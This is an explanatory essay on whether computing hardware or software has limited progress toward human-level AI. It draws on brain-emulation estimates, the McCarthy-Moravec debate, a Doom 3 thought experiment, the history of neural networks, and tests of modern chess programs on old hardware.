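# Hardware and Software as Limits on Human-Level AI: Could Today's Computers Run a Brain Emulation?

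## The question and what it depends on

Human-level AI is AI that can do the full range of mental work that people do. It requires a program that produces those abilities and a computer that can run the program fast enough to be useful. Researchers have long disagreed over which of the two is limiting progress. One way to make the disagreement more precise is to ask whether today's computers could run the algorithm of the human brain if we had it. Another is to ask whether human-level AI could still arrive if computing power stayed at its present level while research on programs continued.

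In principle, almost any computer could run a brain emulation. Russell (2019) explains in *Human Compatible* that one general-purpose computer can imitate any other, as Alan Turing showed in the 1930s, so an ordinary laptop could do the work of the largest supercomputer if it had enough memory and time. Sandberg and Bostrom (2008) argue similarly in *Whole Brain Emulation* that if thinking is a computation that brains carry out physically, a computer can carry it out too, although they add that this does not make it feasible. The dispute is therefore about how many operations and how much memory an emulation would need, and how long it would take to run.

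### Three questions in one

People usually have in mind a brain emulation, a program that reproduces a particular brain's activity by modelling its parts and their connections. Sandberg and Bostrom's roadmap starts from a detailed scan of one brain and ends with a software model faithful enough to behave essentially as the original would. They distinguish this from a simulation, which matches the outward results without matching the inner workings. *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025* (Zanichelli, Schons et al., 2025) keeps the distinction and illustrates it with a language model trained on somebody's diary. The model may write convincingly in the diarist's style, but it will probably invent an answer if asked about a childhood memory that the diary leaves out. An emulation would recall the memory or report that there was none. One question, then, is whether today's computers have the speed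 and memory to run a brain emulation if somebody supplies one.

A machine with human abilities need not work like a brain. A program that does what a brain can do, by whatever internal method, is a functional match. Whether today's computers could run a functional match is a separate question from whether they could run a brain emulation. A faithful emulation would itself be a functional match, so the least demanding functional match cannot need more computing power than the least demanding emulation, and it may need far less. Carlsmith (2020), in *How Much Computational Power Does It Take to Match the Human Brain?*, notes that the most efficient way of doing a task may resemble neither the brain's way nor that of current AI systems. Today's computers might therefore be able to run human-level AI even if they could not run an emulation.

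Outside thought experiments, people also have to find the program, and they use computers to do so. Researchers try many methods that fail. In machine learning, where a program acquires its abilities by adjusting itself to examples, even a method that works requires training first. AlphaGo Zero, DeepMind's program for the board game Go, played about five million games against itself in training. A computer that could comfortably run the finished program might be far too weak to produce it.

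The worm *C. elegans* shows that an emulation can be missing even when hardware is hardly an obstacle. It is a millimetre long and has 300 neurons, or nerve cells, and biologists published a map of their wiring in 1986. A single graphics processor, a chip that does many calculations side by side, can now simulate whole insect-sized nervous systems, which are hundreds of times larger. Programs can also do part of what the worm does, and BAAIWorm, a model from 2024, reproduces its zigzag crawl. Yet nearly forty years after the wiring map, Zanichelli and colleagues could point to no complete emulation. They attribute the delay mainly to missing measurements, which a faster computer would not have supplied. Large recordings capture only about half of the worm's neurons at once. When experimenters stimulated neurons and followed the signals across 23,433 pairs of them, the signals often did not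 flow as the wiring map predicts, because some chemical messages travel outside the mapped connections.

### Units and quantities

Computing power, or compute, is the rate at which a machine performs operations. It is usually measured in FLOP/s, the number of FLOPs per second. A FLOP is one arithmetic operation on numbers with a fractional part, such as multiplying 3.7 by 0.042. The PlayStation 5 games console reaches 10.3 trillion FLOP/s, according to PlayStation Blog's *Unveiling New Details of PlayStation 5* (2020). A person doing one such operation every second would need more than 300,000 years to do what the console does in one second.

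Powers of ten make numbers of this size easier to handle. The console's rate is about 10¹³ FLOP/s, where 10¹³ is a one followed by thirteen zeros. Each step in the exponent is a factor of ten, or an order of magnitude. The Ferranti Mark I, the first commercial electronic programmable computer, executed about 10³ instructions per second, by Russell's figures, which puts the console some ten orders of magnitude ahead. (An instruction is not quite the same thing as a FLOP, but the difference is small beside a gap like that.)

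A fast processor is of little use without enough memory to hold its data. The console has 16 gigabytes (16 billion bytes) of memory, and a byte holds roughly one letter of text. Its memory bandwidth, the amount of data the processor can fetch from memory per second, is 448 gigabytes per second, enough to read the whole memory 28 times a second. Dividing the console's FLOP/s by its bandwidth gives about 23 operations for every byte fetched. A program that does only one or two operations with each byte will therefore leave most of the console's arithmetic capacity idle. A computer can also have too much memory for its speed. Moravec (1998), in *When will computer hardware match the human brain?*, recalls that the early Apple Macintosh computers kept the same processor speed while their memory grew from an eighth of a megabyte to four megabytes. The last of them could hold much larger programs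 but ran them intolerably slowly.

Running a program and finding one are also measured in different units. Running compute is a rate, the FLOP/s needed to operate a finished program, while training compute is the total number of FLOP used to produce a trained system. Carlsmith describes an image-recognition program that takes about 10¹⁰ FLOP to classify one image and took about 10¹⁹ FLOP to train. At its peak rate, and if memory were no obstacle, the console could classify an image in a thousandth of a second, but training the program would take it eleven days. The training figure excludes discovery compute, the total used in all the experiments that led people to a working method.

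The brain's basic part is the neuron, a cell that receives signals from other neurons and sends out its own. A human brain has about 10¹¹ of them. Neurons pass signals to one another at junctions called synapses. Moravec's round figure for the number of synapses is 10¹⁴, and Russell's is 10¹⁵. Moravec guessed that one synapse stores about a byte, in which case even the lower count would need 100 terabytes, the memory of more than 6,000 PlayStations. The signals are mostly spikes, brief electrical pulses, and a neuron can send up to about a thousand of them per second. Estimates of the brain's computing power often start by multiplying numbers like these, and Carlsmith found a range of 10¹³ to 10¹⁷ FLOP/s plausible.

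### What "if the algorithm were known" may grant

People who suppose the brain's algorithm known can mean very different things by it. A formula that Sandberg and Bostrom use for any system that changes step by step helps to separate them:

x(t+1) = f(I, x(t))

For a brain, x(t) is the complete state at moment t: which neurons connect to which, how strong each synapse is, and what every cell is doing. The input I comes from the senses. The rule f takes the state at one moment and gives the state at the next.

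Somebody might mean only the brain's learning rule, the part of f that strengthens or weakens synapses with experience. Bostrom (1998), in *How Long Before Superintelligence?*, thought it plausible that the brain uses very few such rules, maybe two or three. Besides hardware, he wrote, producing a mind from them would take an adequate initial architecture and a rich stream of sensory input. Cameras and microphones can provide the input. The architecture is harder to supply, especially if much of the brain's structure is inborn. Bostrom argued that most of the cortex, the brain's outer layer, is not built for one fixed purpose. His evidence included an experiment that routed visual signals in newborn ferrets to the part of the cortex that normally handles sound, which then became sensitive to visual features. Whales and dolphins are an obvious objection, since they have larger cortices than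 people but no abstract language. Bostrom replied that a fairly simple difference could account for this, perhaps an inborn drive to learn about abstract relationships. Even if he is right, someone with the learning rule and a suitable architecture would have only something like a newborn, which would need more computing to grow up and would become a new person.

The second assumption is that we have a model of how neurons work that is accurate for every type of cell and synapse. This model would give us all of f for any human brain, but not x. Similarly, someone who knows the rules of chess can't resume an adjourned game without knowing where the pieces stood. A brain has hundreds of trillions of such pieces.

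On the most generous reading, "knowing the algorithm" means having the complete state of one adult brain and the rules for updating it. Sandberg and Bostrom call the record of such a state a brain database, and their central hypothesis is that the database and the local update rules would be enough for an emulation. Nobody would need to understand why the cortex is organised as it is or how the whole brain produces intelligence, though they expect that in practice people would need some understanding to decide which data matter. This is an odd sense of "knowing", since someone with a working emulation might understand thought no better than before. But it is the only one of these readings that would let anyone start an emulation of a particular person, because a learning rule or a neuron model contains no one's memories. Sandberg and Bostrom require an individual emulation to retain most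 of the original brain's memories and skills, and its activity to be more like that of the original brain than of any other.

The 1986 map of the worm's wiring fell well short of a brain database. It lacked most of the properties of the individual cells, and it combined data from five animals, including a larva and a male, so it did not describe the state of any one worm.

How far the question is about hardware depends on what we assume we already have. If we have the complete state of a brain, we need only enough speed and memory to run it. If we have only a learning rule, we must also count years of training, and if we have only a neuron model, we must also count the work of scanning a brain.

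### McCarthy, Russell and Moravec

John McCarthy, one of the organisers of the 1956 Dartmouth College summer programme that gave AI its official start, thought that the computers of thirty years earlier, in the late 1970s, were "fast enough if only we knew how to program them" (*What Is Artificial Intelligence?*, 2007). He acknowledged that some people believed much faster computers were needed as well as new ideas. He offered no calculation, but argued that programs already had plenty of speed and memory, and that their abilities were limited to the mental mechanisms their designers understood. If a program needed a great deal of computation to match people at a task, he took this as a sign that its designers did not understand the task.

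McCarthy's claim is about functional matches, since he did not think AI had to copy the brain. It is very hard to refute, because a defender can answer any example of a slow program by saying that a better one exists and nobody has found it. Bostrom took the opposite view of the same period, arguing that AI could not possibly have succeeded in the 1970s because the machines then had about the computing power of an insect. That argument works only if human abilities require something near the brain's computing power, which McCarthy would have denied.

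Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley, agrees with McCarthy that software, not hardware, is holding AI back, though he does not extend the claim to the 1970s. He wrote in 2019 that running a badly designed algorithm on a faster computer "just means you get the wrong answer more quickly". He thought nobody yet knew how to make a really intelligent machine, even one the size of the universe. He did allow that faster machines have one important benefit, since they shorten experiments and so speed up research. He also told the podcast Aventine that new algorithms were the reason anybody could use the added computing power.

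Moravec, who worked on robot vision, emphasized hardware. He held that the performance of AI improves "at the same pace that AI researchers get access to faster hardware", and from past trends he expected cheap computers to match the brain in the 2020s. Russell could accept much of this. If faster machines mainly speed up experiments, progress in software will tend to follow progress in hardware, even though no amount of hardware would make up for a bad program.

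AI Impacts, a research group that studies when advanced AI might arrive, points out in its forecast *Human-level hardware timeline* (2017) that human-level AI could come before both hardware and software are as good as the brain's, since an advantage in one may make up for a weakness in the other. The group counts hardware as human-level only if it costs no more to run than a person. Valuing human labour very roughly at $100 an hour, it arrives at a price limit of $2.6 million for a machine that lasts three years. Moravec set a stricter limit, saying that machines with human-like performance would make economic sense at about $1,000 per "brain". A laboratory that wanted only to show that an emulation runs could ignore both figures and use the largest supercomputer it could get.

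## A correct program that runs too slowly: Doom 3 on a 1970s computer

McCarthy and Moravec were already arguing in the 1970s about whether the computers of the time were fast enough for AI. Moravec (1976), in *The Role of RAW POWER in INTELLIGENCE*, held that AI needed vastly more processing power than anybody had. McCarthy replied within three weeks. In *Comments on "The Role of RAW POWER in INTELLIGENCE" by Hans Moravec* (1976), he saw "no guarantee" that the ideas of the day would produce human-level intelligence even with a billion times more power, a thousand times what Moravec thought necessary. He already believed, as he would repeat in 2007, that the machines of the day were fast enough.

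A thought experiment helps show what it would mean for hardware to be the obstacle. Doom 3, a computer game that id Software released in 2004, sends the player through the dark corridors of a research base on Mars, where monsters attack and lamps cast moving shadows. Suppose that programmers in the late 1970s try to build this game on the machines of the time, and that they know exactly what to write and make no mistakes.

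### Seventeen minutes a frame

Doom 3 required a processor running at 1.5 billion cycles per second, 384 megabytes of memory, and a graphics card with its own 64 megabytes. The VAX-11/780, which many university departments bought after its launch in 1977, executed about a million instructions per second and could hold at most 8 megabytes of memory. The Cray-1, the leading supercomputer of the period, reached a peak of 160 million FLOP/s but also had only 8 megabytes.

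The game shows the player a rapid series of still pictures, or frames. A billion operations per frame is a reasonable round-number assumption. At 30 frames per second, the processor has about 50 million cycles for each frame, so the graphics card would have to do most of the billion operations. The card has to colour some 300,000 points on the screen, often several times because the scene has several lights, and a billion operations would allow it about 3,000 for each point.

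At a million operations per second, the VAX would take 1,000 seconds, or about 17 minutes, to produce one frame. Ten minutes of play at 30 frames per second is 18,000 frames, which would take 208 days. The VAX is 30,000 times too slow. If the Cray could sustain its peak speed, it would take about six seconds per frame and 31 hours for the ten minutes of play. Even if each frame requires ten times fewer operations than assumed, the VAX would take three weeks.

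These figures ignore memory, which could matter more than speed. The games columnist Shamus (2014), in *Experienced Points*, made a similar estimate of how long a computer from 1970 would take to draw a single frame of Borderlands, a 2009 shooting game. He used Moore's law, the observation that the number of transistors on a chip doubles about every two years, and loosely treated each doubling as a doubling of speed. Twenty-one doublings make a modern processor about two million times faster than one from 1970, so a frame that takes a thirtieth of a second today would have taken about 20 hours. Counting the graphics card as fifteen more processors raised the estimate to 13 days.

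He then gave the old machine the 8 kilobytes of memory of a 1975 Altair, an early home computer. A single texture, the image that the game wraps around an object as its surface, takes up a megabyte. The machine would have to read it from disk in 128 pieces at about 115 milliseconds each, or about 15 seconds for every polygon (one of the flat shapes that make up the scene). The finished picture would not fit in memory either, so the machine would have to build it in about 500 blocks and process the whole scene again for each one. His total was just over 16 years, about 450 times as long as the arithmetic alone.

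The Altair is an extreme example, since large computers of the 1970s had hundreds of times more memory. A VAX could hold several such textures at once, along with the picture. But Doom 3 would still need more than fifty times the VAX's memory, and every disk access would add to the 208 days.

### What patience can cure

The team's program could miss its deadline, be too big for the memory, cost too much to run, or be impossible to test because each trial takes too long. Waiting longer can solve some of these problems but not all of them.

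A game has a deadline because the player reacts to what is on the screen. Even in 2004, on computers that barely met the requirements, the frame rate could fall below ten per second in a heavy fight, and the monsters then attacked in slow motion. On the VAX, a player who saw a monster raise its arm could wait until the next day to decide whether to duck. Nobody would call this the same game, even though the program's output would be correct and two very patient people could play it as others play chess by post.

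A film has no such deadline, because the audience sees the frames only after the computer has finished all of them. Slowness that ruins a game may therefore be only an inconvenience for a film. One of Shamus's readers, a summer student at IBM in 1976, remembered colleagues making a short film of a few moving spheres and blocks by ray tracing, a method that works out a picture by following rays of light. They ran a mainframe for days, wrote a frame to video tape every few hours, and presented the film at a major graphics conference. The reader thought it lasted about three minutes, which cannot be right, because a week of work at that rate would yield only a few seconds.

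Waiting longer can also make up for too little memory, but only if the computer has enough disk space. The program keeps most of its data on disk and fetches a little at a time, as in Shamus's calculation, which makes it run more slowly. The disks of the 1970s held at most a few hundred megabytes each, and Doom 3 took up about two gigabytes, so the team would need several of them.

The team could make the program somewhat faster by buying more computers. The work of drawing a frame is easy to divide, so each computer might draw a different part. In the best case, they would need 30,000 VAXes at more than $100,000 each, for a total of over $3 billion. Alternatively, they would need nearly 190 Crays at about $8 million each, though Cray Research sold only about eighty of that model.

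A team that could not afford this could instead wait for prices to fall. In Shamus's example, computers double in power eight times while the old machine is still drawing its frame. If the whole job, disk included, sped up at that rate, somebody who waited five years and then bought a new machine would finish in less than three more years, about eight years before somebody who started at once. It is often sensible to delay a very long computation, but only as long as hardware keeps improving.

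Testing is the problem that patience does least to solve. A programmer runs the program, sees what is wrong, changes something and runs it again. If the programmer spends a time *h* on each change, and each run takes *c* operations on a machine that does *s* operations per second, then *N* rounds take:

total time = N × (h + c/s)

Suppose the team needs a thousand rounds, each change takes a day, and each run covers ten minutes of play. On the VAX, c/s is 208 days. A person could wait that long for one worthwhile result, but a thousand rounds would take about 570 years. On a machine that runs the game at full speed, c/s is ten minutes and the project takes under three years.

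The formula also shows that faster hardware helps little once the game runs at full speed. The thousand runs then take up only a week of the three years, so a computer a thousand times faster would save the team about a week. They would save much more time by finding a way to make changes faster.

Assuming a thousand runs of ten minutes each is too pessimistic for much of the work, though. To check whether a shadow falls in the right place, the team needs only one frame, which takes 17 minutes. That was not a long wait at the time, when many programmers handed in punched cards and came back hours later for the result. A thousand single frames would take the VAX twelve days, and a patient team could probably write most of the drawing code this way. But single frames would not show them whether the fights were exciting, or let them track down a fault that appeared only after five minutes of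 play. How much a slow machine hampers a project therefore depends on how long the program must run before its makers learn something from it.

### The argument that slow, clever machines should already exist

If AI were waiting only for faster hardware, one might expect to find programs that are already as clever as people but take a very long time to think. Their absence then looks like evidence that hardware is not the problem. Programmers made this argument in January 2019 in the comments on a story that johnnyb submitted to Slashdot, *Will the End of Moore's Law Halt AI Progress?* One of them wrote that better hardware "won't get you different answers, just faster answers", and concluded that the real bottleneck was knowledge of how intelligence works. The argument has four premises:

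1. A faster computer gives the same answers as a slower one, only sooner.
2. If hardware were what held AI back, people could therefore run human-level programs now and wait for the answers.
3. Slow answers would still be valuable, so somebody would be doing this.
4. Nobody is.

A faster computer gives the same answers as a slower one if the program is fixed, there is enough memory, and the input doesn't change while the program runs. This is less true of a program that has to respond to a changing world. A car that takes an hour to recognise a pedestrian does so too late to be useful. One commenter under johnnyb's story raised real-time image recognition as a task that could use enormous computing power, and another replied that AI research, unlike a game, can wait for its results. Both have a point, because how much speed matters depends on the ability. In *ripples and puddles*, Moravec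 granted that existing hardware might seem sufficient for reasoning but called the idea "preposterous for sensing", since eyes and ears take in megabytes of data every second. A slow machine could prove theorems or study a recording, but it could not catch a ball.

This exception does not show that hardware is the limit, because human-level AI includes a great deal of mental work that can be done slowly. A commenter observed that a program able to think for a year and then produce something useful would be far ahead of anything available in 2019. People would surely have paid for such a program, given that IBM devoted days of mainframe time to an animation of moving spheres.

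Some programs are so slow that nobody will ever see an answer. The Center on Long-Term Risk's *Artificial Intelligence and Its Implications for Future Suffering* (2014) mentions AIXI(tl), a design by the computer scientist Marcus Hutter that is optimal in theory but that most AI researchers consider unusable. Roughly, it runs every possible program up to a chosen length for a limited number of steps and acts on the output of the best one. A 300-bit program is shorter than this sentence, yet there are about 10⁹⁰ of them, more than the number of atoms in the observable universe. In a sense, then, a clever program exists on paper but is too slow to be useful.

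A defender of the argument can fairly reply that AI here needs a more efficient program, not better hardware, because no computer will ever be fast enough to run this one. The AI researcher Ben Goertzel, whom the Center on Long-Term Risk quotes, similarly argues that coping with limited time and memory is a central part of intelligence, and that AI would be a trivial problem without those limits. If he is right, we can't say whether we know the algorithm until we say how much hardware it may use, since someone might know how to build a mind for an impossibly large computer but not for a real one.

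The weakest premise is that people could run human-level programs now if hardware were the limit. This assumes that somebody has already written them. But slow hardware can also prevent people from finishing a program, as the 570-year project shows. If that is what happened, we would expect to find half-finished ideas that never worked well enough for anyone to pursue, followed by useful programs once computers became fast enough to test them, rather than slow, clever machines. Neural networks later followed something like this course. We therefore cannot infer from the absence of slow, clever machines whether we lack the knowledge or the hardware fast enough to acquire it.

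In *Today's Computers, Intelligent Machines and Our Future*, written in 1978, Moravec estimated that the computers he used for his work on robot vision were a hundred thousand to a million times too slow to match the human nervous system at tasks for which it is specially wired. This gap, he wrote, was "distorting our work", because it created problems where there were none and made others impossibly difficult. On this view, slow hardware delays the right program and also leads researchers to spend years on shortcuts that a faster machine would make unnecessary, and from which they learn rather little about how to write the program they really want.

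There is evidence against giving the hardware limit too much weight. *Why early singularities are softer* (2010) is Sandberg's summary of a talk he gave with Carl Shulman of the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence. They noted that hardware capacity had grown a billionfold since 1970, and the number of people in computer science twentyfold, but machine intelligence had not improved as radically. Faster machines had helped with chess, computer vision and text, but better software often seemed to bring larger jumps. They suspected that the real limit was the need for rare insights that had to come one after another, in which case ten thousand people working for one year would probably not achieve more than a thousand working for ten.

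Some of this fits the idea that slow trials hold research back. Sandberg lists experiments among the bottlenecks, since researchers must wait for the results before moving on. But faster computers shorten only the computing time, so they will not help much if most of the time goes into designing the experiment. McCarthy had also said in 1976 that a billionfold increase in computing power might not be enough.

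Moravec's side has a partial answer. A program that needs a certain speed may show almost no benefit from faster hardware until that speed is close. A VAX made a thousand times faster would draw one frame of Doom 3 per second, which is still too slow to play. An observer who looked only at playable games would conclude that the extra speed had achieved nothing. Moravec also tied progress to the hardware AI researchers could get, and their machines may not have sped up as much as hardware capacity has grown since 1970. But this reply could be used to explain away almost any period without progress. It is convincing only if abilities do appear once the hardware is fast enough, and without many new ideas.

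The claim that nobody has a slow, clever machine is also dated. It was reasonable in January 2019, when another commenter could ask for a chat program better than the 1960s program ELIZA, but few people would ask for that now.

### Where the analogy breaks down

The thought experiment gives the 1970s team a clear goal and much of the method for reaching it, which AI researchers of the time did not have. The makers of Doom 3 could look at a frame and see at once that a shadow was missing or that a monster had walked through a wall. In 1977, Frank Crow had described the way the game computes its shadows, and in 1978, James Blinn had published the technique that makes its flat surfaces look rough and dented. The 1970s team could have read both papers as they came out, but their computer could not have carried out the methods 30 times a second.

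AI researchers had people as examples of what they wanted, but no agreed method for building it. When a program failed, they could rarely tell whether the idea was bad, the program contained a mistake, or the machine was too small. McCarthy's objection to Moravec applies here. If nobody had discovered how to draw a three-dimensional scene, a VAX 30,000 times faster would not have produced Doom 3. The thought experiment shows that a correct program can be useless without fast enough hardware, but it assumes the correct program exists, so it cannot show that human-level AI was ever limited only by hardware.

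Even when the method is known, programmers often find a program's faults by running it. In its usual fast form, Crow's method drew the wrong shadows whenever the viewer stood inside one. John Carmack, the lead programmer of Doom 3, and others found a dependable fix only around 1999 and 2000, once graphics cards were making the method practical for games. Perhaps somebody would have found it in 1980 if people had been walking around inside such scenes then.

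The thought experiment also requires Doom 3 itself, though a much simpler game might have given people most of what they wanted. In about 1973, students at NASA's Ames Research Center wrote Maze War, in which players hunt and shoot one another through corridors that they see from the inside. It drew the walls with a few straight lines and lacked Doom 3's shadows and Martian setting, but it was the same kind of game and ran on a small computer of the day. Reproducing Doom 3 frame by frame is like emulating a particular brain, whereas Maze War is closer to a functional match, at least for players who mainly wanted the chase. If a much simpler program could reproduce human abilities in a similar way, we could infer little from the brain's computing power about how much a machine needs.

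Programmers have also repeatedly got more out of old machines than the designers expected. A reader of the blog post *what would happen if computers never got any faster* (2020) recalled how people made the Atari 800, a home computer from 1979, play recorded sounds, synthesise voices and display 80 columns of text on hardware built for 40. The reader was also writing a ray tracer for it. A commenter on Slashdot (2025) said the original Doom was unplayable when programmers first moved it to the Amiga, another home computer, but got a lot faster as people kept working on a machine that had no successor.

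In both cases, the programmers knew that it could be done, and those who worked on the Amiga version started from a finished game that already ran well on other computers. They had to make a working program need less computing power, which is much easier than finding a working program. The gains from such work also have limits. The essay *Contra Yudkowsky on Doom from Foom #2* argues that no engineer, however clever, is likely to get Unreal Engine 5, a modern system for building games, to run on a graphics card from 2000, let alone on an Atari 2600 from 1977. It adds that programmers usually needed only a few years to find out what each new generation of hardware could do.

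Rough figures for Doom 3 support the same conclusion. The team could draw a sixteenth as many pixels and show ten frames per second instead of thirty. This would cut the computation by a factor of 48, and players of the time might have put up with the coarse, jerky picture, but the VAX would still be about 600 times too slow. To close that gap, the team would have to remove the moving shadows and most of the detail, and at some point they would be making a different game.

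In May 2025 LaurieWired, a researcher at Google, asked on the social network X what would happen if manufacturers stopped producing new processor designs. Carmack replied that more of the world than many people imagine could run on outdated hardware if software optimisation "was truly a priority" (TechSpot, 2025). He argued that scarce computing would become expensive, which would make companies optimise their software. Many of today's products are made of many small programs that send messages to one another, written in languages that the computer has to translate while the programs run. Developers could rebuild each product as a single program in the processor's own instructions.

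Carmack was talking about everyday software, much of which is slow because nobody has had a reason to make it fast. Doom 3 has far less waste to remove, since its makers were already struggling to fit it onto the computers of 2004. It is hard to say which a future AI program would resemble. A first working version might well be very wasteful, and optimisation could then let it run on much weaker machines. But somebody would have to get that first version working, and Carmack thought innovative products would become much rarer without very cheap and plentiful computing.

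## Known algorithms on slow machines: neural networks and chess

The Doom 3 team knew the right program but lacked the machine to run it. Neural networks were in a similar position, since their training method was decades old before it beat its rivals at recognising photographs. With chess programs and language models, people instead ask how well a recent program would run on a computer from the 1990s.

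### A method that seemed to fail

A neural network consists of layers of simple units loosely modelled on neurons. Each connection between units has a weight, a number that sets how strongly one unit affects the next. Researchers train the network by backpropagation. They give it an example, compare its output with the right answer, and calculate how changing each weight would change the error, working backwards from the last layer. Then they adjust every weight slightly. Because each adjustment is small, a network may need anything from thousands to trillions of examples, according to Understanding AI's *Why the deep learning boom caught almost everyone by surprise*.

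Several groups independently invented backpropagation in the 1970s and 1980s, and it raised great hopes. Hinton, Srivastava and colleagues recall in the lecture course *Neural Networks for Machine Learning* that most serious machine learning researchers had given up on it by the late 1990s. It seemed unable to make good use of many layers, and a rival method, the support vector machine, worked better and required less expertise.

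Opinion changed in 2012, after a contest called ImageNet in which programs had to sort photographs into 1,000 categories, with five guesses for each photograph. Krizhevsky, Sutskever and Hinton describe their winning entry, now known as AlexNet, in *ImageNet Classification with Deep Convolutional Neural Networks* (2017). AlexNet was wrong on 15.3 per cent of the photographs, compared with 26.2 per cent for the next best entry. They trained it for five to six days on two graphics cards, using 1.2 million labelled photographs. Bengio, LeCun and Hinton write in *Deep Learning for AI* (2021) that AlexNet had a few novelties but was basically the kind of network that Yann LeCun's group had been developing for many years.

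Geoffrey Hinton, who had helped to develop backpropagation, said in a 2015 lecture, *Introduction to Deep Learning & Deep Belief Nets*, that "we all drew the wrong conclusions" about why the method had failed. He attributed the failure to labelled datasets that were thousands of times too small, computers that were millions of times too slow, bad starting values for the weights, and the wrong rule for turning a unit's total input into its output.

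These factors are not measurements, and in the earlier lecture course Hinton and colleagues had put them at hundreds for the data and thousands for the computers. Two training runs give some idea of the gap. In 1989 LeCun's group at Bell Labs trained a network to read handwritten digits, which took a workstation three days and, by a rough count, 6 × 10¹⁰ FLOP. AlexNet took about 5 × 10¹⁷ FLOP, some seven million times as many, so the same workstation would have needed about 60,000 years. The Cray-2, the fastest supercomputer of 1985, could have done it in about eight years at its peak speed, only some 500 times as long as the graphics cards took. So whether computers were thousands or millions of times too slow depends largely on the computer. A veteran of Thinking Machines, which built highly parallel computers in the 1980s, told Web of Stories that people did try neural networks on the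 company's machine and that it was "thousands of times too slow".

Faster computers alone would not have produced AlexNet in the mid-1980s, because it also needed a large dataset. Its training photographs fill more than 200 gigabytes uncompressed, while a large disk at the time held a few gigabytes. The photographs came from the web, which did not exist yet, and people recruited online labelled them by hand. Bengio and colleagues attribute AlexNet's victory to this dataset as well as to Krizhevsky's efficient use of graphics cards.

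Speech recognition gives some further support to the view that hardware mattered. Before graphics cards were available for this work, a few researchers went to great trouble to run neural networks on special chips, and Bengio and colleagues report that these networks were competitive with the best systems of their day. In 2009, two graduate students using graphics cards achieved an error rate of 23.0 per cent on a standard test, slightly better than the previous best of 24.4 per cent.

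Prejudice against neural networks also played a part. A leading computer vision conference rejected a paper by LeCun and his collaborators because it used neural networks, which the reviewers thought gave no insight into how to design a vision system. A faster computer would have changed their minds only if somebody had used it to get a result they couldn't ignore.

### The 1989 digit reader, trained again

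In *Deep Neural Nets: 33 years ago and 33 years from now* (2022), Andrej Karpathy, then director of AI at Tesla, tested how much of the progress since 1989 came from better methods. He rebuilt LeCun's digit reader as closely as he could. It had 9,760 parameters (the weights and other numbers that training adjusts), compared with AlexNet's 60 million. He trained it on 7,291 small grey images, using each one 23 times.

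Training that took three days in 1989 took about 90 seconds on Karpathy's laptop, roughly 3,000 times faster. He thought adapting the training to a graphics processor could make it another hundred times faster. The original images seem to be lost, so he used digits from a later collection, shrunk to the same size. His copy of the network misclassified 82 of the 2,007 test digits, or 4.1 per cent, close to the 5 per cent LeCun's group reported.

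He then brought in methods from the following 33 years, without adding data or making the finished network slower to run:

| Change, added to the ones above it | Mistakes on 2,007 digits |
|---|---|
| Copy of the 1989 network | 82 |
| A different measure of error during training | 87 |
| A newer rule for adjusting the weights | 72 |
| Shifting the training images by up to a pixel | 43 |
| Switching off random units during training, and a simpler output rule for each unit | 32 |

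After the first change, the network made no mistakes on its training images but did no better on new ones, so most of the later gains came from stopping it from memorising the training images. Altogether, the new methods removed about 60 per cent of the mistakes. They also made training take nearly four times as long, and Karpathy estimated that the 1989 workstation would have needed almost twelve days to train the network.

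More data helped even without the new methods. With 50,000 training images, the old network made 54 mistakes. With the new methods as well, it made 24, though the difference between this and the 32 it made with the new methods alone is small enough to be luck. The extra data did not slow down the finished network, but it would have made training much longer. Karpathy showed the old network the 50,000 images a hundred times, which is thirty times as much training as in the original and would have occupied the workstation for about three months.

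So LeCun's group could have built a much better digit reader on the machine they already owned if they had known what Karpathy knew. But he soon ran out of easy improvements. Several important later inventions matter only in much larger networks, and he concluded that a time traveller to 1989 would eventually have needed a bigger computer to get any further.

### A modern chess program on a 1994 PC

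A chess program looks ahead through possible sequences of moves, scores the positions it reaches, and chooses the move that leads to the best result against good replies. It can examine more positions on a faster machine. Better software scores the positions more accurately and spends less time on clearly bad moves.

IBM's Deep Blue relied heavily on speed. In 1997 it examined 200 million positions per second using 30 ordinary processors and 480 special chess chips, according to Coding Horror's *Chess*. That year it beat the world champion, Garry Kasparov, under standard tournament time limits, according to AI Impacts' *Historic trends in chess AI*.

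In 2020 a member of LessWrong, an online forum, posted an estimate of the hardware that a modern program would have needed to do the same. The member had Stockfish 8, a leading free program from 2016, play about 10,000 games against older programs and against versions of itself limited to examining fewer positions, then used published benchmarks to estimate roughly which old processor would have run Stockfish at each speed.

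Chess players measure strength by Elo rating. A player rated 200 points above an opponent can expect to score about 75% in games between them. At 140 billion instructions per second, Stockfish had a rating of about 3,400. At 68 million, its rating was about 2,830, close to Kasparov's 2,850. Intel's 100-megahertz 486 processor, used in home computers from 1994, executes about 70 million instructions per second. With the right software, a desktop PC might have challenged the world champion three years before Deep Blue did.

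The difference in positions examined per second is even larger. In a follow-up, the experimenter cited a benchmark in which Stockfish, running on a 75-megahertz Pentium from 1995, examined about 6,200 positions per second, some 30,000 times fewer than Deep Blue. The two counts are not quite comparable, because programs differ in how much work they do on each position. The experimenter also compared Stockfish with older programs for ordinary PCs and estimated the gain from software at two to three orders of magnitude, or about ten years of hardware progress. This is a hardware overhang, meaning that machines are already more than powerful enough for a program nobody has written yet.

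The experimenter did not run Stockfish on a real 486, and some of the assumptions favour the old machine. Stockfish had a gigabyte of memory throughout, which was almost unheard of on a 486, and old processors searched only about half as many positions per instruction as modern ones. The experimenter thought that correcting for memory would shorten the ten years by less than one. Correcting for the processors would take off about 18 months, the time computers took to double in speed. Ratings from games between programs may also not carry over exactly to games against people. These doubts could move the date by a few years, but they could hardly account for the whole difference between a home PC and Deep Blue.

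Better software could not always make up for slow hardware. Halving Stockfish's speed lowered its rating by about 30 points at the fast end of the range but by about 300 at the slow end. At 4.3 million instructions per second, the slowest speed in the experiment, its rating fell to about 1,900, that of a good club player. That speed is still four times that of the VAX on which the 1970s team tried to run Doom 3.

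A modern program may also have an advantage over an old one only because it was designed for fast machines. Paul Christiano, an AI researcher, raised this possibility in *How much chess engine progress is about adapting to bigger computers?* (2021) and proposed testing old programs on new hardware as well as new programs on old hardware. The LessWrong experimenter ran the first kind of test in *Benchmarking an old chess engine on new hardware* (2021). Rebel 6, a strong program from the 1990s, lost all 1,000 games to a current Stockfish on the same modern computer. Faster hardware alone clearly did not close the gap, but the size of the gap can't be estimated from a match in which one program lost every game.

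A comparison of two closer versions of Stockfish, from 2013 and 2021, was more informative. A good home processor became about eight times faster over those years. The experimenter attributed 30 to 50 per cent of the improvement in rating to hardware and the rest to software. Each doubling of speed adds fewer rating points than the last, so software tends to account for a larger share over longer periods.

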